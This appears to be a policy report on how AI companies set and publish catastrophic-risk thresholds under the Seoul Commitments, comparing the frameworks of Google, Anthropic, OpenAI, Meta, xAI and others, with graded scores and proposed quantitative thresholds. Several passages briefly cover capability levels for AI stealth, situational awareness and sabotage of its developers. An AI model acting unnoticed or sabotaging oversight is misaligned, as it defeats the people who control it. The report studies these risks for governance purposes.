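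Google sets "alert thresholds" to warn that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. These thresholds draw on test results and expert opinion. When a model reaches one, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model is still far from that level and its risks are acceptable, the response may include moving the alert threshold. That is sensible when a test has become too easy, but it also means that Google controls the alert threshold as well as the critical level.

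Version 3.1 of Google's framework, published in April 2026, added "tracked capability levels" for less extreme risks that may appear sooner. They cover two domains. One is chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the other combines AI research with misalignment, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. One tracked level concerns stealth and situational awareness, roughly a model's ability to act unnoticed and to understand its own circumstances. Google had narrowed its critical levels in September 2025 to focus on the gravest threats, so the tracked levels cover some of the less severe risks below them.

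For AI research, Google may also use evidence of how much its models are speeding up its own work. The company reasons that outsiders might try harder than its testers to extract dangerous advice from a model, but are unlikely to put significantly more effort into AI research than Google does. This is a good argument for using internal evidence, though relying on it makes the assessment difficult for outsiders to repeat.

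*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, describes the update as an improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and a higher security standard. It adds that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little external accountability.

### Anthropic's thresholds before and after February 2026

Anthropic has changed its thresholds more often than the other companies, or at least has documented the changes more fully. On 24 February 2026, it replaced version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) with version 3.0 (2026), and it issued four more versions by July.

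| Subject | Version 2.2, May 2025 | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons made by people with basic training | Significant help to make and use CBRN weapons | The same for chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage | Unchanged |
| Weapons made by expert teams | Substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes | Significant help to threat actors, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, with potential damage far beyond COVID-19 | Ability to replace scarce world-leading specialists, with potential damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
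| Sabotage by AI | Considered under the lower research threshold | AI with enough access and ability to make a later global catastrophe much more likely | The same, under a new name |
| Automated research | Two levels: doing all entry-level AI research work, and dramatically accelerating progress | Could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one | Could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost, or progress doubles for reasons linked to automation |

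The first row barely changed, except that it no longer includes radiological and nuclear weapons. METR listed cyber operations among the subjects of version 2.2, but none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 concerns cyberattacks. This omission is notable because OpenAI classified a model as Critical on this risk the same year.

Version 3.3, issued in May 2026, rewrote the second row to match the threat Anthropic was worried about. Under version 3.0, a model only had to help a team significantly. Now a well-resourced team must be able to use the model to design and deploy a new weapon from start to finish, where it would otherwise have had to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists. The policy describes such a team as having millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes, and it compares the model with a world that has only the AI of 2023. This level of help is harder for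 a model to provide, but the new version also covers weapons with effects comparable to those of COVID-19, while the old one covered only weapons that could do far more damage. Whether the threshold is now harder or easier to meet overall depends on the model.

The threshold for automated research has been even less stable. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded its threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own to a checkpoint that prompts more testing, and added a threshold for AI research. In March 2025, it split the new threshold in two. The lower level was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher, and if a model crossed it, Anthropic would have to make a case that misalignment risks were under control.

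On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower level, but that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 dropped that level. A new threshold for sabotage serves part of its purpose, though sceptics could see the change as removing a threshold just as a model was about to reach it. The new threshold applies whenever AI has enough access and ability to make serious sabotage plausible, even if it cannot replace a junior researcher. A model could reach it earlier or later than the old one.

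Under version 3.0, a model would cross the remaining research threshold if it "could compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the rate of progress or the productivity of researchers. The two differ because doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it meant the rate of progress.

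Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, gives an example of what doubling the rate of AI progress would mean. If developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their methods become three times as efficient, the "effective" scale of AI training grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 per year. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two years of that growth into one, increasing the scale by a factor of 9 × 9 = 81.

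The current threshold is met if either of two conditions holds. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects progress at double the normal rate, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause. The normal rate is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has observed without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster.

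In July 2026 Anthropic added that the second condition is not met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even when AI has made it dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Suppose that progress would have slowed from a factor of 9 to a factor of 3 per year because chips were scarce, but AI researchers brought it back up to 9. AI has doubled the rate, since two years of progress at a factor of 3 (3 × 3 = 9) now take one year, but the threshold has not been crossed. Anthropic argues that the trend may well continue in such a case without accelerating, and the threshold is meant to detect the start of rapid self-improvement. The weakness is that progress could jump as soon as chips became plentiful again, because the same capable models would already be at work. The first condition would be met in this case only if the models could replace the entire research staff.

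OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement is much higher on this measure, requiring progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. If the baseline were again a factor of 9 per year, progress at that rate would be a factor of 9⁵, or about 59,000, per year, compared with 81 for Anthropic. OpenAI's alternative test, a superhuman research scientist, might well be met first.

Anthropic's threshold covers progress that the company "expects", so it can be met before any existing model meets it. In a securities filing on 10 November 2026, quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), Anthropic said it had determined that the threshold was met, based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, the company had said that it did not consider the threshold met by its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, though it was uncertain.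 Zinner points out that this is consistent with the filing.

Anthropic also changed the purpose of its thresholds, which now lead to recommendations for the whole industry and a separate list of plans for Anthropic itself.

Anthropic has also changed what it means by "catastrophic". Its 2023 policy defined the term with rough numbers of deaths and dollars, as OpenAI's framework still defines severe harm. Version 3 gives no numbers and describes catastrophic risks as the most severe potential harms, "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says that it uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions, such as the one in California's Senate Bill 53, in separate compliance frameworks, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. A model could therefore be below a threshold in the voluntary policy and still pose a catastrophic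 risk as the law defines it. Anthropic can change only the voluntary thresholds, with its board's approval.

### Meta's threat scenarios

Unlike these three companies, Meta starts by listing catastrophic outcomes, then writes threat scenarios that could bring each one about. A model reaches the critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out one of these scenarios. Meta also has high and moderate thresholds, which depend on how much a model helps someone towards carrying out a scenario.

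METR reproduces Meta's three outcomes for chemical and biological weapons. In the first, people with low or moderate skill obtain known weapons of medium impact. Meta gives two scenarios for this, in which a small cell becomes able either to succeed at complex scientific work or to consistently carry out difficult laboratory procedures. In the second, highly skilled people obtain biological weapons as powerful as known high-impact ones, either by producing such an agent on a larger scale or by improving a weaker one. In the third, a group with extensive resources speeds up the development of a biological weapon with significant new capabilities.

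Meta's framework comes closer than most to giving the specific examples of intolerable situations requested in paragraph II of the Seoul Commitments. It describes the people Meta is worried about and what they would be doing.

The word "uniquely" makes Meta's critical threshold hard to reach, however. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a small group has a 10% chance of making a weapon without a model and a 40% chance with it. Anthropic would probably say that the model "significantly helps". But Meta could argue that its model did not uniquely enable the attack, because the group might have succeeded without it. Meta could argue the same if another company's model offered similar help. Such a model might still reach Meta's high threshold, which depends on the amount of help.

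Meta's approach also depends on thinking of the right scenarios. Its list leaves out any attack that Meta has not imagined, though a general capability threshold such as OpenAI's might still cover it. OpenAI says that Meta's framework partly informed its own criteria for choosing which risks to track.

### How the companies chose, and whether they asked their governments

OpenAI uses five criteria to decide which risks to track. There must be a plausible path from the capability to severe harm, and a way to measure the capability. The harm must be severe, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy. It must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it on that scale or at that cost with the tools of 2021. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, approves the description of each threat. The criteria explain why OpenAI tracks some risks and not others,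 but they explain less about where it sets the thresholds. For instance, the framework does not explain why the Critical threshold for self-improvement is five times the 2024 rate rather than three or ten times.

Google arrives at a particular level by tracing routes to harm, although it does not publish every step. Anthropic gives its reasons mostly in its record of revisions, where it admits, for example, that the research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Microsoft says it chose qualitative thresholds because they offer flexibility while understanding of frontier risks is still developing. G42 calls its two dangerous capabilities an initial list, and Magic refers to its current understanding of the threats.

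Some of the similarity between frameworks comes from borrowing. OpenAI credits both Anthropic and Meta, and says its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Google cites work by Anthropic, OpenAI, METR and the UK government. Borrowing is a reasonable way to develop standards in a young field, but it makes agreement between two companies weaker evidence for a threshold than if they had reached it independently.

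Under Paragraph II, home governments should also help inform the thresholds "as appropriate". OpenAI is the most explicit about this, saying that when it assesses which capabilities create severe risks, it considers feedback, where appropriate, from "the U.S. government and its partners", academics, independent experts and industry bodies. It plans to consult the government on stronger safeguards for nuclear and radiological risks, partly because much of the relevant information is classified.

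Google says it may involve governments in its development and deployment practices where appropriate. Flynn and colleagues add that the September 2025 version built on work with experts in industry, academia and government. They do not say which government, or whether the experts gave advice on the thresholds. In version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic promises to share recommendations with policymakers and to report on its efforts to encourage regulation, but it does not describe asking the US government where the thresholds should be.

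METR quotes general descriptions of thresholds from Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, G42 and Magic, and none of these mentions a government either. Magic says it will seek input from "relevant experts", but only on its tests. Companies may have taken government advice, especially about weapons, without saying so publicly. But neither OpenAI nor Google names a threshold that it set or changed because of what its home government said.

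## Signatories that published late, in part or not at all

Twelve of the twenty signatories have published frameworks, and the other eight have not met the only Seoul commitment with a deadline. In August 2024, METR compared three frameworks, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. When METR (2025) repeated the comparison in March 2025, a month after the deadline, it had twelve, so the deadline probably prompted most of the other nine. METR still listed the same twelve companies in December 2025, so no company that missed the deadline by more than a few weeks published a framework that year.

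Ten of the twelve companies that had a framework by March were original signatories. The other two, Magic and NVIDIA, appeared on the official list only three days before the deadline. MiniMax and 01.AI joined the list on the same day but had no framework by March.

The Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, graded the sixteen original signatories in a public tracker. The grades reflect its own opinion of each written policy and, where it had evidence, of how far the company had carried the policy out. The Midas Project (2025) announced on 19 February that Anthropic had the highest grade, a B-, and that six companies had an F. Ten of the sixteen, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI, had not publicly fulfilled every component of the promise. Six original signatories have no framework on METR's list, so they probably received the Fs. The other four of the ten would then have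 published something but still fallen short.

The count of signatories that published is more useful than the grades their policies received, because the grades depend on what the graders think a good policy looks like. The grades also went out of date quickly. The Midas Project called every company's thresholds vague, including OpenAI's, but OpenAI replaced its framework two months later.

### xAI's draft

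xAI (2025) published its *Risk Management Framework (Draft)* on 10 February, the day the Paris summit opened. The company expected the draft to apply to "future models not currently in development", which excluded everything it was then selling or training. It promised an updated version within three months.

xAI missed its own deadline of 10 May 2025 for a new version of its safety framework. *xAI's promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported this after The Midas Project noticed the missed date. In July, xAI released Grok 4 without a system card, the report on safety tests that developers usually publish with a new model. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) contrasted this with Musk's long record of warnings about AI. The finished framework (xAI, 2025) is dated 20 August, 102 days after the deadline.

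xAI released Grok 4, its most important model of the year, during the three-month delay. The draft did not apply to Grok 4 if the model was already in development in February, which seems likely given its July release, and the final version came out after the launch. xAI may have had internal thresholds, but it had probably published none that covered Grok 4 at release.

xAI has kept the document more current since then. xAI (2026) issued a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* on 30 June 2026 that borrows terms from the European Union's code of practice. xAI has signed the code's safety chapter, so European rules may now be doing more than the Seoul promise to keep the framework up to date.

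### The eight companies without a framework

| Company | METR's entry in late 2025 | Latest evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | None | None by June 2026, by its own account |
| Mistral AI | None | None by June 2026 |
| MiniMax | None | None, according to a conference paper of June 2026 |
| 01.AI | None | None, according to the same paper |
| Inflection AI | None | METR's list |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | METR's list |
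| IBM | A summary of its existing governance practices | METR's list |
| Samsung Electronics | A framework for on-device AI | METR's list |

The evidence that a signatory published no framework is strongest for Z.ai and Mistral. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, had seven experts grade nine leading AI companies for its *AI Safety Index* (2026). The index, which used evidence up to 3 June 2026, recorded both companies as having signed at Seoul and published no framework. In the accompanying survey, Z.ai itself chose the answer "No official Safety Framework published (yet)".

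The conference paper *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, most of whose authors work at Chinese universities, finds that none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework and that eight of the twenty signatories have broken the promise. The second figure comes from METR, so it is not an independent check on the last four companies in the table. One of those companies could have published since.

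IBM published a summary of how it already governs its AI, but METR did not count it as a framework for managing severe risks. Samsung published a document on AI that runs on the user's own device, which is a small part of what the commitments were about.

Mistral has signed the whole of the European code, which commits providers of the most capable models to establish a safety and security framework before they put a model on the market. It may therefore have written a framework and kept it private. So may IBM, which has also signed, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. But at Seoul the companies promised to publish their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute ranked Mistral last of the nine companies overall and reported that its leaders consistently play down frontier risk. It also quoted Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, on military customers: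 "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business." Mensch was talking about weapons policy, not the Seoul Commitments, but the attitude is hard to reconcile with a promise not to deploy dangerous models.

### The Chinese signatories

As Chinese companies, Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI have a defence that Mistral lacks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) gave Zhipu (Z.ai) a failing grade but cautioned that it was scoring companies on self-governance, which is much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. China already regulated advanced AI, so its companies had less need for voluntary policies.

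Since August 2023, providers of public-facing generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models with Chinese regulators and pass a security assessment before release. This is more than any Western government required when the companies signed at Seoul. But *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* points out that the assessments mostly concern content and security, such as whether a model upholds "core socialist values" or discriminates. A model that could help someone make a pathogen could still pass. The rules give Chinese companies a reason to put less effort into voluntary policies in general, but they do not replace a threshold for catastrophic risk.

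Seventeen Chinese companies also signed voluntary safety commitments at home in December 2024, under a state-backed industry alliance. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* lists Zhipu and 01.AI among the first signatories. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, found strong similarities with the Seoul text, including promises to have testers attack models in search of severe threats and to be open about what models can do. The companies also promised to assess models before release and to fix problems promptly. None of these promises involves naming a level of risk at which a company would stop.

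In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework with "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings and "red lines" that can trigger limits on further development or release. A Chinese signatory could adapt it without borrowing from an American rival.

Z.ai seems to have some concern about the risks of advanced AI. In October 2025 its chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed an open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. He was the only leader from the nine companies in the 2026 index to have signed. Z.ai also told the Future of Life Institute that it had an internal plan for keeping very advanced AI controllable, but had not published it because the field was moving fast and the solutions were uncertain. Anthropic and OpenAI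 face the same pace and uncertainty, but they published their frameworks and have since revised them.

### "Not a frontier model"

A company without a framework could also argue that none of its models is advanced enough to meet the commitments' definition of frontier AI.

This argument is strongest for Samsung and IBM. A model small enough to run on a phone is unlikely to match the best models in a data centre. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists IBM's flagship as Granite 3.3, a family of small models, while OpenAI's was o3 and Anthropic's was Claude 4. IBM wrote its own transparency report for that project, so secrecy probably isn't why it has no framework. Mistral left the researchers to compile its report.

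The argument is weaker for Z.ai and Mistral, whose current models in the 2026 index were GLM-5 and Mistral Large 3. Both may trail the leaders, but they are almost certainly stronger than anything on the market when the companies signed in May 2024. A company that stays a few months behind could go on releasing more and more capable models forever without owing anyone a threshold. And trailing models can be dangerous. In November 2025, a research institute affiliated with the Chinese government tested fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often people without professional skills could get complete attack code. (Zhipu's models may not have been the two in question.)

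Leading companies use the same argument for individual models. In 2025, OpenAI declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model", since OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did better on many benchmarks. That is a fair application of the definition, but a company with several models can easily use it to exempt most of them.

A company that trains no frontier models has a better excuse for not applying the halt pledge than for not publishing. All the signatories put their names to a document about frontier AI and took whatever credit came with it. Magic published its thresholds before it had deployed a frontier coding model, and METR has written an example framework specifically for "pre-frontier" AI. A company without frontier models could publish a page saying so and stating how capable a model would have to be before the company set thresholds, which would at least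 give outsiders something to check.

### What a missing threshold does to the halt pledge

If a company has never stated its threshold *T*, outsiders have nothing to compare the residual risk *R* with. Suppose government testers found that its model added 5 in 100,000, or even 500 in 100,000, to the yearly probability of a mass-casualty attack. They could not prove from either figure that the company had broken the halt pledge.

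This gives companies a reason not to publish thresholds. OpenAI published one for cyberattacks and then had to admit that Astra had crossed it. A company with no threshold can release a similar model without making any such admission. Critics can show that it failed to set and publish thresholds, as METR and The Midas Project did, but a complaint about missing documents attracts much less attention than a dangerous release would.

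There are two ways to try to apply the pledge to a company that has set no thresholds, but both have problems. One is to treat the examples that ministers gave at Seoul, such as meaningful help with biological weapons, as a minimum for everyone. This is a reasonable moral standard, but the companies never agreed to it. The other is to argue from a sentence in paragraph IV that a company may proceed only if it judges the risk to be below its thresholds, so a company without thresholds may not proceed at all. But that sentence describes what a company does once a model has already reached a threshold, so it probably doesn't support the argument.

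A company might also have a threshold and keep it private. In the 2026 survey, Z.ai said it had a written policy of promptly notifying a regulator if tests put a model above its own "unacceptable-risk" threshold, even if it never released the model. OpenAI said it had no such policy. If Z.ai's answer is accurate, its regulator may be better informed than OpenAI's in this respect, but the public still could not tell whether Z.ai had kept its promise.

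### Gemini 2.5 Pro

When Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, it had published its thresholds but not how the model compared with them. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the model had no model card, Google's usual document on a model's testing and design. Google published a short one 22 days after the release. On 28 April, 34 days after the release, it added a 17-page document with specific test results, which showed "significant" improvements in areas such as hacking, though not yet dangerous ones. Until then, people outside the company could not see how close a widely available model was to Google's thresholds.

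Sixty British parliamentarians complained about Google DeepMind on 29 August in an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), which now lists 63 signatories, accused the company of breaching paragraph VIII of the commitments, which covers the involvement of outsiders. It asked the company to treat any publicly accessible model as deployed, set a timetable for safety reports, and name each model's outside testers and the dates of their work.

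Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5 (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It told TIME that the testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis, and conceded that the government institute had received the model only after its release. In April, a Google executive had explained the missing report by calling the release "experimental" and said that the company had already run safety tests. But Google had by then offered the model to all its free users, hundreds of millions of people, so the "experimental" label meant little.

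The letter is right about what counts as deployment, and its complaint about the delay is fair. It is less clear whether Google broke the Seoul Commitments. Companies that signed them promised to report publicly on what their models can do, but not by any set date, and under paragraph VIII they are to explain how outsiders are involved "if at all". The complaint seems to have a better basis in Google's 2023 promise to the White House to publish a report for every major new release more powerful than the existing best.

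Other signatories also published late or not at all. OpenAI released its deep research tool in February 2025 and published the safety report 22 days later, and xAI had still not published one for Grok 4 when the letter appeared. Joseph Miller, PauseAI UK's director, told TIME that the group had chosen Google partly because DeepMind has its headquarters in London.

Companies also report different progress in implementing their published frameworks. In the 2026 survey, Google described its framework as fully implemented, Anthropic and Meta described theirs as substantially implemented, and OpenAI said implementation was still in progress. These are the companies' own descriptions, and OpenAI may just have been franker than the others.

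## Whether outsiders can compare and check the thresholds

At Seoul the companies agreed that "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Most of the published thresholds would probably fail the UK government's 2023 test, which is that several observers with the same information should agree on whether a threshold has been breached.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) compares how the companies' policies address cyberattacks. Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in what it costs an expert attacker to find unknown software flaws, which two testers could at least try to estimate. G42's threshold concerns automated attacks that "could cause critical damage", so the testers would first have to agree on what counts as critical. xAI had no cyber threshold and relied on its models refusing dangerous requests,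 while Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA acknowledged the risk without setting a threshold. An outsider could not rank these companies by strictness or tell which of them would have to act on a given model.

### How the frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, researchers at SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies' risk management, graded the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria. They adapted the criteria from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. Each criterion is scored 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, where 0% means the company does not mention the subject and 100% means exemplary. A statement that the company "may consider" something scores lower than a firm commitment.

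| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
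| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best score on every criterion | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

The low marks partly reflect a deliberately ambitious standard. They are harder to excuse given the last row, which shows that a framework made entirely of provisions that at least one company has already written would score three times the median.

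Copying would help least with risk analysis, which includes thresholds. No company expressed the risk it would tolerate as a probability multiplied by a severity. Eight of the twelve scored 10% or less for putting numbers on their thresholds, and none scored above 10% for setting numerical targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a rule that fewer than 1% of attempts to get round a model's refusals may succeed. So an outsider usually has no figure for *T*, the tolerated risk, or for how well the safeguards must work.

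Some individual provisions were good. Anthropic got full marks for stating how often it would test its models, measured in both time and computing power. G42 scored 90% for promising annual external audits, as did OpenAI for its methods of drawing out a model's full abilities during tests. xAI published five steps through which AI could contribute to a chemical or biological weapon.

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for looking for kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, and the median score for measures against loss of control was 6%. All twelve scored zero for promising to let outside testers report their findings without interference. That is probably the most serious gap for anyone who wants to check a threshold, since a company could hire excellent testers and still suppress an unfavorable result.

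Revisions have sometimes made checking harder. Google's second version gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of what would meet its AI research threshold, but the third refers only to "historical rates". xAI's February 2025 draft contained specific thresholds that the final version, published in August, omitted. Outsiders could use the draft's thresholds to see that Grok 4 exceeded them on cyber tests, although the draft probably did not cover that model.

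The scores measure what companies have written, not what they do, and a clear threshold earns points even if it is far too high. The scores also depend on what the graders count. Meta narrowly beat Google on these scores, but AI Lab Watch, a scorecard of companies' wider conduct, gave Google 20% and Meta 5%. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, which came third.

### Advice on drawing the line

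*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advised companies and governments to aim for "good, not perfect" thresholds and to err on the side of safety. The group that wrote it, at the University of California, Berkeley, had consulted people from industry, government, academia and civil society.

Raman and colleagues recommend deciding how to treat uncertainty. In a hypothetical example, the threshold is a rise of 20 percentage points in novices' success at a dangerous task, and a trial finds a rise of 12 points, with a confidence interval from 1 to 23. The model passes if the company looks only at the average, but not if the top of the interval has to be below 20. Raman and colleagues would have the company run a larger trial when the interval includes the threshold. Without a rule set in advance, two observers could look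 at the same data and disagree about whether the model passed.

They also want a safety margin. For a model whose weights the developer will publish, they suggest a threshold perhaps halfway to the level of a human expert. They also argue that some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because people can get around virtually all of them. Such thresholds would be stricter than the halt pledge, which takes safeguards into account, and easier to check, since an outsider would have to test only the model and not its safeguards.

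They are just as cautious about baselines, and prefer to compare a model with sources such as internet searches and technical manuals rather than with existing models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) warns that shifting baselines can produce a "boiling frog" dynamic, in which risk grows gradually without being noticed, and notes that companies still have no common baseline.

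Raman and colleagues propose thresholds for eight kinds of risk, including weapons, discrimination and mass unemployment. These are less precise than the general advice. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it is "substantially more useful" than baseline sources, and they define "substantial" only as greater than detectable. Their examples of numerical thresholds use the placeholders *x*, *y* and *z* instead of actual percentages. They reasonably offer these thresholds as a starting point, but two testers could easily disagree about whether a model had crossed one.

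They do not think companies should choose the thresholds alone. They cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set them. Almost 97% thought it was technically feasible to halt development or deployment immediately when a model breaches a threshold.

### Expected harm as a common unit

In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to convert the companies' wordings into minimum thresholds that everyone could share. For misuse, they measure all the thresholds by the harm a model would be expected to add each year, which they calculate in four steps.

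1. List the ways in which attackers could cause harm, such as phishing or ransomware. For each of these pathways, multiply the number of attempts per year (*N*) by the probability that an attempt succeeds (*P*) and the harm per success (*h*).
2. Do this once for a world without AI and once for a world with the model, and subtract the first result from the second.
3. Add up the differences for all the pathways.
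4. Multiply the total by an exposure factor (*s*) that depends on how the company releases the model. Public access through the company's own service counts as 1. Restricted access counts as less, and publishing the weights can count as more.

In symbols, with 0 for the world without AI and 1 for the world with it:

added harm = *s* × Σ (*N*₁*P*₁*h*₁ − *N*₀*P*₀*h*₀)

This is one way of estimating *R*, the residual risk, with the release conditions as the mitigation.

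In an illustrative example with a single pathway, criminals make 10,000 attempts a year, 2% succeed, and each success does $1 million of damage. The baseline is 10,000 × 0.02 × $1 million = $200 million a year. A new model raises the success rate to 3%, which adds $100 million and brings the damage to $300 million. The company in this example may add no more than $50 million a year.

| Release | Exposure factor | Added harm per year | Under a $50 million threshold |
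| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Public access | 1 | $100 million | Forbidden |
| Restricted access | 0.2 | $20 million | Allowed |

The same model can be above or below the threshold, depending on who can use it. The company could accept an exposure factor of at most 50 ÷ 100 = 0.5, so its restrictions have to remove at least half of the misuse.

The method also lets an outsider see which estimate to question. If the company's own testers expected the success rate to rise only to 2.4%, the added harm would be $40 million and public access would be allowed. A critic could then ask for the evidence behind the 2.4% figure, which is more productive than arguing about whether a model's help is "meaningful". But the decision then depends on a difference of about half a percentage point, and it is doubtful that anyone can measure the success of future crimes that precisely.

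### Results for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this cost among ten pathways and estimate how much a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, would add.

| Release | Added harm per year | Range, for a baseline of $100 billion to $1 trillion |
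| --- | --- | --- |
| Published weights | $135.8 billion | $27.2–271.6 billion |
| Public access | $67.9 billion | $13.6–135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $39.3 billion | $7.9–78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers only | $0.32 billion | $0.06–0.63 billion |
| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |

The reference point for these figures is $1 billion a year. That sum comes from California's law, which applies it to a single incident rather than to a year. Only the figures for vetted access and internal use fall below the reference point. To get below it, a company would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of what public access allows.

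These numbers are much less reliable than they look. Anterola and colleagues describe their inputs as "author-calibrated priors, not independently verified estimates". They chose the figures for the ten pathways to add up to $500 billion, and they cite no source for the exposure factors. The result for vetted customers, for instance, assumes that vetting removes 99.9% of the harm from the least skilled attackers.

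The estimate for ransomware against large companies shows how much depends on such choices. Anterola and colleagues assume that the model adds 5,000 attempts a year to an existing 50,000, that 60% of the new attempts succeed and that each success costs $4 million, which comes to $12 billion in added harm. The 60% comes from a simulated attack on a company network, which Mythos Preview completed in six out of ten runs. When they instead multiply estimates for each stage of an attack, they get 8.4%, and they do not resolve the discrepancy. They also assume that existing attackers gain nothing from the model. If those attackers' success rate also rose from 50% to 60%, there would be 8,000 more successful attacks, adding $32 billion in harm.

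A bigger problem with the $1 billion reference is that, by the same calculation, a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add about $49.9 billion through public access, mostly by helping with phishing, fraud and ordinary malware. Claude Opus 4.6, which failed all ten of its runs, was already on sale. Either the estimates are far too high, or $1 billion is too low to separate dangerous models from ordinary ones. The figures leave out any help that AI gives defenders, but even if defenders completely cancelled out the common attacks, more than $18 billion would remain.

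Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum cyber threshold based on a task rather than a dollar amount. A model reaches it by completing the 32-step simulated network attack within a fixed computation budget. No model had done so before 2026. In April, GPT-5.5 succeeded in two runs out of ten and Mythos Preview in six, so a shared threshold would have applied to both. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High under its framework, which led to extra safeguards, but Mythos Preview triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, because the policy no longer had a cyber threshold.

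This is close to what the Seoul Commitments called for, since any tester with the model and the simulation could repeat the check. The statistics need more work, though. The proposal requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky run. But with the type of interval it specifies, a single success always meets that requirement (one success in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%). The result therefore depends heavily on the number of runs. A model with a 5% chance of succeeding on each run would reach the threshold 40% of the time in ten runs, and over 99% of the time in a hundred. Anterola and colleagues do insist on fixing the number of runs in advance.

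### Biology and automated research

For biological weapons, the same method produces no threshold. Anterola and colleagues divide an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiply the chances of success at each. If a model raised the chance of successful planning from 50% to 100%, the overall chance would only double, and it would remain tiny as long as making and delivering the weapon were very hard. But attackers can complete some stages in more than one way, and an estimate that considers only one of them is too low. For example, two independent ways of obtaining a pathogen, each with a 10% chance of success, give a combined chance of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

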